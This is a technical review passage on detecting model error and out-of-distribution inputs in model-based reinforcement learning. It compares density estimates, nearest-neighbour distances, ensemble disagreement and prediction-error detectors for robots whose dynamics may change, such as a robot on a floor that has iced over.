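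An autoencoder avoids choosing neighbours. One network $E$ compresses $x$ to a few numbers, and another network $D$ reconstructs $x$ from them. Both are trained on the recorded data, and the score is the reconstruction error $\lVert x-D(E(x))\rVert^2$. Computing it takes one pass through the networks, however large the dataset was. But reconstruction error isn't a density, and it can be low far from the data. Suppose the robot has only driven straight, so its left and right wheel speeds were always equal. A linear autoencoder with one internal number learns to copy that shared speed. It will then perfectly reconstruct a pair of wheel speeds ten times higher than any in the data, as long as the two are equal.

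A normalising flow does estimate a density. It is an invertible network $f$ that maps each data point to a point $z=f(x)$, trained so that the mapped points follow a simple distribution $p_Z$, usually a standard Gaussian. The density of $x$ is then

$$\log p(x)=\log p_Z(f(x))+\log\left|\det\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|.$$

The determinant accounts for how much the mapping stretches or squeezes space around $x$. A flow has to be trained separately, and its architecture is restricted to keep the determinant easy to compute. Once trained, however, it can evaluate the density in a single pass without stored data. Other likelihood models include autoregressive networks, which predict each variable from the earlier ones, and variational autoencoders (VAEs), which give only a lower bound on the density.

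### Why density and model error come apart

There is a simple condition under which distance to the data limits the error. Suppose that the true dynamics change by at most $L_p$ per unit of distance in $x$, that the model's prediction changes by at most $L_\theta$, and that the model's error at the nearest recorded point is $\varepsilon$. In a deterministic environment, the triangle inequality gives

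$$e(x)\le\varepsilon+(L_p+L_\theta)\,R_1(x).$$

This is only an upper bound, so a large distance does not imply a large error. If the robot's model has learned that displacement equals speed times time, its predictions will be correct in a corridor 200 metres from any training data, if the floor is the same. Low density therefore does not guarantee model error. How well a network extrapolates depends on whether it has learned the simple law or only a curve that fits it locally.

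A model can also be wrong where data is dense. When the robot docks at its charger, a latch either catches and stops it or misses and lets it roll back at 0.2 m/s. Two approaches that differ by a millimetre can end differently, so $L_p$ is enormous and the bound is almost uninformative. Even after thousands of recorded dockings, a smooth network will predict about 0.1 m/s of rollback near the boundary, which is wrong in both cases. The "wet-chicken" system of Depeweg and colleagues has a similar abrupt jump.

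So data density helps detect model error where the dynamics are smooth and the model extrapolates badly, but it helps less at contacts, where a robot's errors often matter most.

### When unfamiliar images look more likely

All of this assumes that the density estimate is right, and for images it often isn't. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained Glow, a normalising flow, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and evaluated it on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. In bits per dimension, where lower means more likely, the CIFAR-10 test images averaged 3.46 and the house numbers 2.39. Each image has 3,072 dimensions, so the average log-density was about 3,300 bits higher for the house numbers, even though they were unlike anything in the training set.

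A flow trained on pictures of clothing likewise gave higher likelihood to handwritten digits than to clothing. VAEs and PixelCNN, an autoregressive model, behaved the same way, and averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained flows made almost no difference. But a flow trained on house numbers did not give higher likelihood to CIFAR-10, so the effect was not symmetric.

Nalisnick and colleagues explain the effect by variance. In a high-dimensional distribution, the density can be highest at the centre although almost no samples fall there. Samples from a standard Gaussian in $d$ dimensions lie at a distance of about $\sqrt d$ from the mean, and the log-density at the mean is higher than theirs by $d/2$ on average. Data with the same mean as the training set but a smaller variance lie closer to this peak. For a training distribution $p^*$ and an unfamiliar distribution $q$ with the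 same mean $x_0$, a second-order expansion gives

$$\mathbb E_q[\log p]-\mathbb E_{p^*}[\log p]\approx\frac12\operatorname{Tr}\!\left\{\nabla^2\log p(x_0)\,(\Sigma_q-\Sigma_{p^*})\right\},$$

where $\Sigma$ is a covariance matrix. In the restricted class of flows they analysed, the second derivative is negative, so a smaller variance in $q$ makes the difference positive. House numbers have roughly the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 and less variance. As the formula predicts, making images greyer raised their likelihood. Images of a single constant colour scored highest of all.

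One natural fix is to flag inputs with unusually high likelihood as well as those with low likelihood. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) did this for groups of images by comparing their likelihood with what is typical of the training data. The test fails when out-of-distribution inputs have likelihoods similar to those of the training data. For a Glow model trained on photographs of faces, the likelihoods of CIFAR images were so close to those of the faces that the test could not reliably reject the CIFAR images without also rejecting faces.

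Other explanations concern what the network learns. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020) found in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* that flows learn correlations between neighbouring pixels, which many kinds of image share, and little about what the training images depict. Changing the architecture improved detection.

In *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024) ask why these models never generate the unfamiliar images to which they assign such high likelihoods. They answer that density is probability per unit of volume, so it can be very high in a region that contains almost no probability. Their example is a mixture of two Gaussians in three dimensions. The familiar one has standard deviation $\sigma$ in two directions and a tiny $\epsilon$ in the third. The unfamiliar one has weight $\delta$,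 and its standard deviation is $\sigma$ in one direction and $\epsilon$ in the other two. The density is higher at the unfamiliar centre when $\epsilon$ is less than about $\sigma\delta$. With $\sigma=1$, $\delta=10^{-6}$ and $\epsilon=10^{-7}$, it is ten times higher there, although only one sample in a million comes from the unfamiliar Gaussian. They therefore treat an input as familiar only if its likelihood and its estimated local dimension are both high.

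These accounts are compatible, and each probably explains part of the effect. *Resultant* (2024) still describes the fundamental reasons as unresolved, and notes that another popular explanation, that simpler images get higher likelihood, does not account for the effect when both sets of images are equally complex.

I would be wrong to blame only the networks, though.

 

A threshold on density can misclassify data even when the density model is perfect. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best test for unfamiliar data compares the density under the familiar distribution with the density under the unfamiliar one. *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (2024) points out that a threshold on raw likelihood amounts to assuming that unfamiliar data are uniformly distributed. Whether data are uniform depends on the choice of variables. Suppose the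 robot's recorded speeds are spread evenly between 0.1 and 2 m/s. If the state contains kinetic energy instead of speed, the same records are 20 times denser at the slow end than at the fast end, and a threshold may start to flag fast driving.

Raw likelihood thresholds are therefore unsafe on images, but they may work better on a robot's state and action, which often amount to a few dozen numbers. In *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026) tested a flow on 47 tabular datasets, most with fewer than 100 columns. Its average area under the ROC curve was 0.86, the highest of 14 detectors. They attribute the difference from images to tabular data's lower dimension and weaker correlations between variables.

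However, their definition of failure is lenient. A flow fails only if most of the other detectors beat it, each by a substantial margin. On one dataset the flow scored below 0.5, which is worse than chance, but this did not count as a failure because most of the other detectors also scored below 0.5. The result is good evidence that flows are competitive on low-dimensional data, but weaker evidence that their likelihoods can be trusted on such data. None of the tables tests a dynamics model, and the variables along a robot's trajectory may be more strongly correlated than those in the tables.

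Predictive likelihood is less prone to this problem, at least with a Gaussian model. An outcome near the centre of the predicted distribution gets a high likelihood, and the prediction is accurate in that case.

### Neighbour distances against ensembles

The most direct comparison in reinforcement learning comes from Qiao, Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *SUMO*, whose method scores imagined transitions by a nearest-neighbour search. For a state, an action and the model's predicted next state $\hat s'$, the score is

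$$u=\log\left(1+\lVert(s,a,\hat s')-(s,a,\hat s')^{(k)}\rVert\right),$$

where the superscript marks the $k$-th nearest recorded transition, with $k=1$ by default. Because $\hat s'$ is a prediction, the agent can compute this before acting.

Qiao and colleagues tested the score on 15 datasets from D4RL, a standard collection of recorded behaviour, covering three simulated running and hopping robots. For each dataset, they trained an ensemble, trained a policy inside the model with no penalty for uncertainty, and ran the policy for 100 imagined steps from each of 100 starting states. They replayed all 10,000 imagined state-action pairs in the simulator to obtain the true one-step errors. SUMO had the highest rank correlation with the error on 11 of the 15 datasets. Its average correlation was 0.83, against 0.71 for the largest pairwise distance between ensemble members.

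On six of the datasets, they also varied what the search compares and tried two other methods. The table gives average rank correlations with the true error on those six datasets.

| Score | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| SUMO: distance on $(s,a,\hat s')$ | 0.83 |
| Count of similar state-action pairs | 0.83 |
| Riemannian distance | 0.78 |
| Ensemble: largest pairwise distance | 0.70 |
| Ensemble: largest predicted standard deviation | 0.69 |
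| Distance on $(s,a)$ only | 0.63 |
| Distance on $(s,\hat s')$ only | 0.56 |
| Ensemble: one-versus-rest divergence | 0.13 |

Distance computed from state and action alone, which measures data density in the usual sense, did worse than two of the three ensemble scores. SUMO's advantage comes from including the predicted next state. If a recorded transition starts from nearly the same state and action but ends far from the predicted next state, the distance is large, which in a deterministic simulator suggests the prediction is wrong. SUMO therefore partly measures disagreement between the network and a simple model that copies the nearest recorded outcome. But the count-based score did equally well using only state-action pairs, so the problem may be plain Euclidean distance rather than density.

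The test probably overstates how well all the better scores detect model error. Over 100 imagined steps, an unpenalised policy can drift very far from the data, and both distance and error tend to grow as it does. Telling these distant states from ordinary ones is easier than ranking errors among moderately unfamiliar states. The comparison also leaves out the ensemble's standard deviation, one of the most common disagreement scores.

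Qiao and colleagues also substituted SUMO for the uncertainty estimate in four existing offline methods. The average score rose for all four, from 59.7 to 69.3 for MOPO and from 85.6 to 88.2 for the strongest method, on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 is an expert. Training MOPO took 6 hours 41 minutes with SUMO and 7 hours 23 minutes without, because the search runs fast on graphics processors. They say a major limitation is that the search needs more computation as the dimension and dataset size grow.

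### Learning what "near" means

Tennenholtz and Mannor (2021), in *Uncertainty Estimation Using Riemannian Model Dynamics for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, try to replace Euclidean distance with one derived from the dynamics model. An encoder maps state and action to a latent point $z$, and a decoder $f$ predicts the next state from it. The distance between two latent points is the length of the shortest path $\gamma$ between them, measured by how much the decoder's output changes along the way:

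$$d(z_1,z_2)=\inf_\gamma\int_0^1\left\lVert\frac{\partial f(\gamma(t))}{\partial t}\right\rVert dt .$$

For a decoder with mean $\mu(z)$ and standard deviation $\sigma(z)$, the expected local measure of length is the matrix $J_\mu^\top J_\mu+J_\sigma^\top J_\sigma$, where $J_\mu$ and $J_\sigma$ contain the derivatives of $\mu$ and $\sigma$ with respect to $z$. A path is therefore long if the predicted next state or its uncertainty changes a lot along it. Two situations with the same predicted consequences are close, even if they look very different. The uncertainty score is the average distance to the five nearest recorded points.

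In a small grid world of four rooms, this distance reflected the route an agent has to walk through the doorways, while the distance computed from coordinates was a straight line through the walls. Euclidean distance in the latent space reflected the division into rooms but was inaccurate about how far apart they were.

Policies penalised by the Riemannian distance achieved a higher return than those penalised by latent Euclidean distance on eight of nine D4RL datasets, and beat MOPO's published results on seven. Policies penalised by latent Euclidean distance beat MOPO on only one. MOPO sometimes won by a large margin, as on half-cheetah with random data, where its return was 4,114 and the Riemannian method's was 2,560. The comparison with MOPO doesn't isolate the effect of using distance instead of ensemble disagreement, because the dynamics models differ and the Riemannian method also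 uses an ensemble of decoders.

The advantage was clearer on simulated driving tasks with only five recorded episodes each, where the method did significantly better than both the ensemble penalty and latent Euclidean distance. Tennenholtz and Mannor suggest that the geometry of the D4RL robot tasks is close to Euclidean, unlike that of traffic. That would also explain why SUMO's plain distance could match or beat their method on the D4RL tasks. Finding the shortest paths made the method about five times slower than using the decoder's variance, a serious drawback for a planner that must score thousands of imagined steps before each action.

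## Can these signals tell a new state from changed dynamics?

In the tests of SUMO and the Riemannian distance, the simulator's physics never changed. The models made errors because a policy led them to states the data did not cover. A robot in service also faces changed dynamics in familiar states. When a floor freezes, a tyre wears down or a motor weakens, a command the robot has often used there has a new effect.

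### Two kinds of mismatch

Let $d(s,a)$ be the distribution of states and actions in the training data, and $p(s'\mid s,a)$ the dynamics that produced the outcomes. Write $d'$ and $p'$ for their counterparts in deployment. The KL divergence between the new transitions and the old ones splits exactly:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}[d'p'\,\|\,dp]=\underbrace{D_{\mathrm{KL}}[d'\,\|\,d]}_{\text{where the agent goes}}+\underbrace{\mathbb E_{d'}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}[p'(\cdot\mid s,a)\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid s,a)]\big]}_{\text{what happens there}}.$$

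An agent is in a new state when its current state and action lie far from the training data but $p'=p$. The dynamics have changed when $p'$ differs from $p$ at familiar states and actions.

Whether the state is new or the dynamics have changed determines what to do with the old data. If the hospital robot enters a new wing with the same kind of floor, its old records are still correct and it only has to add to them. If a familiar floor freezes, the old records for that floor are no longer correct, and a model that keeps training on them will keep predicting a dry floor.

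Whether a mismatch is a new state or changed dynamics depends on what the state includes. If the robot's state includes a reading from a floor thermometer, a frozen floor gives a reading that never occurred in the training data, so it is a new state under unchanged physics. Without the thermometer, the same floor is a case of changed dynamics. Adding a sensor can therefore let the robot detect a problem before it acts, when it would otherwise discover the problem only by acting.

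### Why disagreement and density miss the change

Once the model's parameters and the stored data are frozen, any score computed from $s$ and $a$ alone has the same value at a given state and action before and after the real dynamics change, because it does not depend on them. This applies to every disagreement score described earlier, to every density estimate over states and actions, and to SUMO, since the next state it uses is predicted by the model.

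Suppose the robot often sets off from a standstill in an outdoor loading bay. On dry ground, a certain push brings it to 1.0 m/s, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Five ensemble members predict 0.98, 1.01, 1.00, 1.02 and 0.99 m/s, so the variance of their means is 0.0002, and there are hundreds of recorded pushes nearby. Overnight the bay ices over, and the same push now gives 0.6 m/s. As on the mopped corridor floor, nothing looks unusual beforehand, so disagreement is still 0.0002 and the density is still high. After the push, the standardised residual is

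$$z=\frac{0.6-1.0}{0.1}=-4,$$

and the negative log-likelihood is $z^2/2=8$ nats higher than for a push that matched the prediction exactly. On dry ground, a residual this large would occur about once in 16,000 pushes. If the noise on ice is also 0.1, then 8 nats is exactly the "what happens there" term for this push, so the average rise in negative log-likelihood measures the change in the dynamics directly.

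Disagreement and density can still rise later, if the change carries the agent somewhere unfamiliar. The robot may skid sideways, for example, which it never did on dry ground. There is a limit to how much this can help. Let $T$ be the total variation distance between the states and actions visited before and after the change. For any threshold, the share of steps flagged afterwards can exceed the share flagged before by at most $T$. The ROC curve therefore never rises more than $T$ above the diagonal, and

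$$\text{area under the curve}\le\frac12+T-\frac{T^2}{2}.$$

With $T=0.1$, no score based on state and action can exceed 0.595. In the loading bay, $T$ may stay small for some time because the robot passes through 0.6 m/s whenever it accelerates and so has plenty of data at that speed.

The argument applies to frozen models. If the robot retrains on its first few icy pushes, the ensemble members may disagree for a while. With enough data from both conditions, they will agree again on a broad average, as they did in the earlier wet-floor example.

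### When past observations are part of the input

Many models take a window of recent observations as input, or summarise the past in a recurrent state. The argument then holds only for the first step after the change. At the robot's second push on the ice, the window contains a standstill, a push and a speed of 0.6 m/s, a sequence that never occurred in training. The density of such a sequence includes the likelihood of the transition inside it:

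$$\log p(s_0,a_0,s_1)=\log d(s_0,a_0)+\log p(s_1\mid s_0,a_0).$$

A density estimate over windows can therefore register changed dynamics, and an ensemble that takes windows as input may disagree on them. The robot must still make one bad push first, but the warning can come before the second. But a low density no longer shows which of the two terms is responsible.

Zhao (2026), in *Detecting is Easy, Adapting is Hard*, tested this intermediate case on a simulated two-legged walker and a simulated cheetah, both controlled from images. A frozen network encoded a short window of observations, and a simple density model fitted to normal operation scored the encodings. When Zhao made the torso three to eight times heavier, the detector's area under the ROC curve was at least 0.99 on both tasks, even for torso weights not used in calibration.

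These changes also made the walker fail badly. With a torso three times as heavy, its average return was about 26, so many of the windows probably showed postures and movements that never occurred in normal walking. With low friction, the walker still walked well, with a return of about 935, and a simpler rule that assigned each window to the nearest cluster classed 99% of the windows as normal. With doubled joint damping, the return was 976 and the rule classed over 99% as normal. The representation therefore seems to reflect how the walker moves more than the physics behind it. It reflects movement only loosely, though, since the rule still classed 46% of the windows as normal when weakened actuators reduced the return to 62.

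### Which signal responds in which case

The table assumes that the input is only the current state and action, and that the residual uses the next state the agent observed.

| | Unchanged dynamics | Changed dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar state** | Density high, disagreement low, residual ordinary | Density high, disagreement low, residual large if the change is large relative to the predicted noise |
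| **Novel state** | Density low, disagreement usually high, residual large only if the model extrapolates badly | Density low, disagreement usually high, residual usually large |

The signals separate the two cases in the top row but not those in the bottom row. Suppose the robot drives onto a steel ramp for the first time and slips. The ramp may always have been slippery, or someone may have just spilled oil on it. The training data contain nothing about the ramp, so they can't show which explanation is right. The robot could learn more by returning to a familiar corridor and repeating a familiar push. A normal residual there would make a general fault, such as a worn tyre, less likely.

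Even in a familiar state, a large residual can have causes other than changed dynamics. The docking latch from the earlier example produces large residuals because the model represents it badly. A broken sensor that reports 0.6 m/s when the robot is moving at 1.0 m/s produces the same residual of −4 as the ice.

### From the first benchmarks to a two-number detector

In *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*, Danesh and Fern (2021) defined the task as detecting when a process's dynamics differ from those in training. They built benchmarks from common reinforcement learning environments, with changes of varying type and intensity, including wind, altered gravity and altered bodies. Their main baseline used a recurrent network to predict future states from past ones and monitored the prediction errors.

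In 2023, Haider and colleagues introduced a detector called PEDM (probabilistic ensemble dynamics model), which became the usual baseline. It uses an ensemble but does not measure disagreement. As Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) describe it in *OOD-RL-Bench*, each member $m$ draws several possible next states $\hat s^{(m,k)}$, and the score is the squared distance from the real outcome to the nearest of them:

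$$u=\min_{m,k}\lVert s'-\hat s^{(m,k)}\rVert^2 .$$

With 500 samples, the one nearest to the icy outcome of 0.6 m/s would typically be about 0.7 m/s. On dry ground, some sample would almost always be very close to the real speed. PEDM is therefore insensitive to ordinary noise, but it responds to the ice because it compares its samples with the observed $s'$.

In *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024) distinguished sensory anomalies, which corrupt the observations, from semantic anomalies, which alter the environment's dynamics. They also argued that independent noise at each step is unrealistic, and added tests in which the noise is correlated over time. Their detector, DEXTER, computes 794 statistics for each state variable over a sliding window and checks for unusual combinations of them.

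*DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) reduced the 794 statistics to two. For each variable, the detector computes the average over the last ten steps and a measure of how similar the latest value is to the other nine. It then scores each pair by how easily random splits of the training data isolate it, and averages the scores over the variables. Training took about 2 seconds, compared with 4 minutes for PEDM and 20 minutes for DEXTER.

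Aljaafari and colleagues trained on 45 episodes and tested on 100, in simulated tasks such as balancing a pole and reaching with an arm. DEEDEE scored higher than PEDM in 11 of 12 settings with correlated noise added to the observations, and in all 12 with similar noise added to the state and action before each transition. PEDM did better on the four tests with severe changes to the actions or forces on the reaching arm, scoring between 0.95 and 0.99 while DEEDEE scored between 0.65 and 0.72. With a severe change in body mass, however, DEEDEE scored 0.72 and PEDM 0.56. Two simple statistics can thus detect many disturbances, but prediction error usually showed a large change in what an action does much more clearly.

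### Scores that rise without a fault

All of DEEDEE's numbers come from comparing steps before and after the fault within one episode. This comparison is flawed because a model's error often depends on the phase of the episode. Suppose the hospital robot starts each trip in an open hall and ends it at the charger, where its model is least accurate. A fault introduced halfway will seem to raise the prediction error even if it has no effect.

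The distortion can be large. Suppose a detector's scores in fault-free episodes are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 1 in the first third of the episode and 2 afterwards. An experimenter who labels the last two thirds as faulty will measure an area under the ROC curve of 0.76, even though there is no fault.

In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag and colleagues ran this check on a simulated lunar lander, with faults starting at step 166 of 500. A detector based on how fast neighbouring trajectories diverge scored 0.812 on fault-free episodes and, in the usual comparison, 0.901 on faulty ones. To correct for the drift, they paired each faulty episode with a fault-free one that used the same random seed and compared the two at the same time step. The detector's score then fell to 0.539, barely better than chance, while PEDM's fell only from 0.935 to 0.874. Drift can also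 hide a fault. A kernel density estimate scored 0.376 on fault-free episodes, which means its anomaly scores tended to fall as the episode went on.

A larger study by the same researchers, *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026), tested 15 detectors in six environments, with ten separately trained policies per environment. Eight of the detectors falsely reported a fault in fault-free episodes. In a pilot with a single policy and the usual comparison, giving the detector the action as well as the state seemed to improve the score by 0.09. With twins and ten policies per environment, the improvement was 0.01.

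However, the correction doesn't separate changed dynamics from novel states. The twins are matched by time step, not by state, so once a fault sends the agent off course, the comparison includes every later difference between them. When the lander's engine command got stuck, the best detector in *OOD-RL-Bench* was the kernel density estimate (0.919), which reacted to where the lander ended up. A comparison at matched states would test the central argument more directly.

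### What the matched comparisons show

The larger study still offers good evidence. One of its faults multiplies every change of state in the simulator by a constant, which exaggerates the effect of each action. Another delays the recorded observations by several steps. This delay is added after the recording is made, so the agent doesn't visit any new states, and each delayed observation is a normal state. The table gives areas under the ROC curve from the matched-time comparison, averaged over five levels of severity.

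| Score | Uses observed $s'$? | Acrobot, exaggerated effects | Lander, exaggerated effects | Breakout, exaggerated effects | Lander, delayed observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density of states | No | 0.554 | 0.602 | 0.784 | 0.509 |
| Ensemble disagreement | No | 0.587 | 0.536 | 0.843 | 0.518 |
| Residual of a single model | Yes | 0.868 | 0.686 | 0.833 | 0.688 |
| PEDM | Yes | 0.948 | 0.790 | 0.727 | 0.733 |

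The results on Acrobot (a two-link pendulum) and the lander match the argument. Density and disagreement are only a little better than chance, while the scores that use the observed next state do much better. The delayed observations are the clearest case because the agent doesn't drift, and there density and disagreement are almost exactly at chance.

Breakout, a simple video game, is the exception. Its state is a random projection of four stacked screens of binary pixels. The altered dynamics multiply the changes in that projection, which probably produces values that no real screen could give. If so, they create novel states immediately, which density and disagreement can detect. The stacked screens also put some history into the input.

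These results contradict the common expectation that ensemble disagreement responds to changed dynamics. *OOD-RL-Bench*, for example, groups disagreement with PEDM as a detector designed for altered transition dynamics. Both use an ensemble, but only PEDM compares its predictions with the observed outcome.

The size of the change also matters for prediction error. On the lander, PEDM scored 0.608 when each change of state was 15% larger than normal and 0.927 when it was 2.2 times as large. It scored only 0.636 when the exaggeration applied just to steps on which the main engine fired. Part of the reason for this low score is that every step after the fault is labeled faulty, including steps the fault doesn't affect. If the engine fires on 30% of steps, a detector that is perfect on those steps and at chance on the rest would score 0.65.

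ACTI, the new detector that gives the larger study its title, compares a transition's likelihood under a forward model, which predicts $s'$ from $s$ and $a$, with its likelihood under a reverse model, which predicts $s$ from $s'$ and $a$. From this comparison it subtracts the normal value for that time step, divides by the normal spread, and averages the absolute result over the last 20 steps. ACTI had the highest average score of the 15 detectors, 0.958, compared with 0.917 for PEDM and 0.864 for disagreement.

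This ranking is weak evidence about changed dynamics. It covers only the four faults that the researchers could scale reliably in all six environments, and three of those corrupt the observations. Disagreement does much better in this ranking than in the table because corrupted observations are unfamiliar inputs.

The reverse model added no measurable benefit. A version with only the forward likelihood, calibrated and averaged in the same way, had a statistically indistinguishable area under the curve and raised the alarm about two steps sooner. Mittag and colleagues therefore recommend the simpler version, which is ordinary predictive likelihood with careful calibration. At medium severity, averaging over 20 steps raised ACTI's score by 0.040, and calibrating for each time step raised it by 0.009. Calibrating for each time step also lets a real robot, which has no fault-free twin, correct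 for drift if its tasks follow a regular schedule.

The researchers also added a measure of how unfamiliar the state and action were, but it brought no improvement and delayed the alarm by about five steps. Such a measure is meant for cases where a working agent reaches an unfamiliar state under unchanged physics, and none of the faults they tested created that situation.

### From the alarm to adaptation

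*Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (Domberg and Schildbach, 2026) uses prediction error to decide when a robot should start learning again. The agent runs DreamerV3, which trains a policy inside a world model. The model continually predicts the next 15 steps, and the agent later compares these predictions with what happened. It averages the absolute error over all steps and variables, does the same for the reward, and starts retraining when either average is more than three standard deviations from its recent mean. It discards transitions from before that point because they may reflect different dynamics.

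In simulation, a walker with one weakened joint and a four-legged robot with a weakened leg both mostly recovered, although at least one run with the four-legged robot failed. A physical model car, trained first in simulation, began driving jerkily and crashing once it was on the real track. The prediction error jumped immediately, and the driving stabilised after about eight minutes of retraining.

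They then put socks on the car's rear wheels. The car sometimes spun out in corners and its reward fell by around 20%, but the averaged observation error barely moved because averaging hid a sharp rise in the angular velocity error. Suppose a state has 20 independent variables and one of them has a standardised residual of 4. The average absolute residual then rises by only about 1.2 of its own standard deviations, too little to trigger an alarm set at three. To detect a loss of grip, an engineer should therefore monitor each variable separately, with a higher threshold to allow for the number of variables.

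The rule may also miss slow tyre wear, because it calculates the mean and standard deviation from recent data, and both may rise as the tyre wears down. The experiments measured how well the robots recovered, but not how often the alarm was correct.

Retraining on every alarm treats all mismatches alike, even though a novel state doesn't make the old data wrong. A robot that could recognise which change had occurred could choose a better response, but Zhao found this much harder than detecting a change. Eight methods for telling familiar changes in torso weight from unfamiliar ones had areas under the ROC curve between 0.48 and 0.67.

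Detecting a change was also not enough to determine how the controller should respond. Fine-tuning the controller on the changed walker reduced its return under normal conditions by 20 in one set of tests and 50 in another. Training a single correction for all conditions reduced that return by 410. The best method left the controller unchanged and learned a separate correction for each known change. It preserved normal walking and raised the return with a heavy torso by 5 to 8 points, from about 26.

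## How closely does one-step disagreement follow one-step error?

Disagreement in a frozen ensemble cannot reveal that the dynamics have changed at a familiar state and action. It is more likely to track error when the dynamics stay the same, because the model's errors then come largely from regions with little data, where the members' predictions can differ. Disagreement can be judged by how well it ranks errors from small to large, matches their size, or identifies the largest ones, and success at one of these does not imply success at another.

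### Ranking, scale and detection

If disagreement were always exactly a tenth of the error across 10,000 of the hospital robot's one-step predictions, it would rank the predictions perfectly by error but would be ten times too small as an estimate of the error's size. A robot that added two standard deviations of disagreement to its stopping distance as a margin would allow for only a fifth of the error.

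A constant score, chosen so that 68% of all errors fall below it, has the right scale on average, since a correct Gaussian standard deviation also covers 68% of errors. But it cannot rank predictions by their error, so it detects errors no better than chance.

A high rank correlation does not guarantee that a score detects the worst errors either. Suppose the score ranks 9,900 ordinary predictions perfectly by error but gives the 100 worst predictions the lowest scores, because the ensemble members all make the same mistake there. The rank correlation is still 0.94, but any useful threshold misses all 100. A score that is high for the 100 worst predictions, low for the rest and random within each group can flag all 100 without false alarms, yet its rank correlation is only 0.03.

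How closely disagreement must follow error depends on how it is used. Pan and colleagues' method trains on the lower-scoring part of each batch of imagined transitions, so the score only has to rank transitions by error. Frauenknecht and colleagues stop a rollout at a threshold, which requires the score to detect errors. For a safety margin in centimetres, the score must also match the error in scale.

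### The 2021 comparison

Lu, Ball and colleagues ran the main systematic test of these scores in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They trained ensembles of seven models on D4RL datasets for two simulated robots, the half-cheetah and the one-legged hopper, and compared each score with the true squared error of the predicted next state.

They measured this error in two settings. In the easier one, they tested each ensemble on recorded data from the same robot under different policies. In the harder one, they trained policies inside the model without any penalty for uncertainty and kept the five whose returns the model overestimated most. They generated imagined rollouts with these policies, then loaded every imagined state and action into the simulator to find the true next state. Because the simulator restarts from the imagined state each time,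 comparing the predicted and true next states gives the one-step error even late in a rollout.

The table gives rank correlations with the true error, averaged over datasets.

| Score | Half-cheetah, recorded data | Hopper, recorded data | Half-cheetah, imagined steps | Hopper, imagined steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble standard deviation | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| Largest pairwise distance | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
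| Largest predicted standard deviation | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Variance of log-likelihoods | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| One-versus-rest divergence | 0.03 | 0.11 | −0.02 | 0.22 |

The ensemble standard deviation ranked errors best in all four columns, but it measures more than disagreement. It is the square root of the total variance $\sigma_*^2$, so it also includes the noise the members predict. As with MOPO's score, this is probably harmless here only because the simulators are deterministic. The largest pairwise distance, which measures only disagreement, was just 0.02 to 0.04 behind.

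The ensemble standard deviation also averages over the members, whereas the maximum scores depend on one extreme member or pair. Lu and colleagues found that the distribution of the maximum scores changed more as they added models, which makes a threshold or penalty weight harder to reuse with an ensemble of a different size. The best number of models depended on the robot, the dataset and the score, and adding models sometimes improved the ranking while weakening the linear correlation.

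The two lowest-ranked scores depend on the shape of each ensemble member's predicted distribution, and Lu and colleagues suspect that errors in those distributions make the scores less reliable. The one-versus-rest divergence also did badly in the later test by Qiao and colleagues, so its poor ranking is unlikely to be due to one implementation.

Even the better scores did not rise linearly enough with the true error to serve as estimates of it. The ensemble standard deviation had a linear correlation with the true error of between 0.52 and 0.64. On half-cheetah's imagined steps, the largest pairwise distance and the largest predicted standard deviation had the same rank correlation with the error, 0.58, but linear correlations of 0.52 and 0.42. These figures don't fully measure how well a score matches the size of the error, because multiplying the score by ten leaves both correlations unchanged.

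Ensemble disagreement, which can be computed before an action is taken, also correlates with the negative log-likelihood of the true outcome. On the recorded data, the rank correlation for the ensemble standard deviation was 0.93 on half-cheetah and 0.89 on hopper. Part of this correlation is built in, because the negative log-likelihood contains $\log\sigma$ and the ensemble standard deviation includes the predicted variance.

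The fall from 0.82 to 0.61 on half-cheetah matters most for planning, because even the best score was noticeably worse at ranking errors in the states that exploitative policies visit. Hopper showed no such fall. The measurement is also less certain in these states, because some imagined states may be physically impossible and the researchers had to clip extreme values before the simulator could use them.

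### When most alarms are false

Lu and colleagues also tested how well each score detects bad steps, which they defined as the worst 10%, 5% or 1% of imagined steps. They reported the area under the ROC curve and average precision, which is the share of alarms that are correct, averaged over thresholds that catch more and more of the bad steps. For random alarms, average precision equals the share of steps that are bad.

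They repeated the test with a different target, the distance from the imagined state and action to the nearest recorded point. The table shows both sets of results for the ensemble standard deviation.

| Steps labelled bad | Large error: area under curve | Large error: average precision | Far from data: area under curve | Far from data: average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst 10% | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.38 |
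| Worst 5% | 0.91 | 0.40 | 0.83 | 0.31 |
| Worst 1% | 0.93 | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.18 |

As bad steps get rarer, the area under the curve for detecting large errors rises slightly, but the average precision falls by more than half. When 1% of steps are bad, an average precision of 0.25 is 25 times better than chance, but about three in four alarms are still false.

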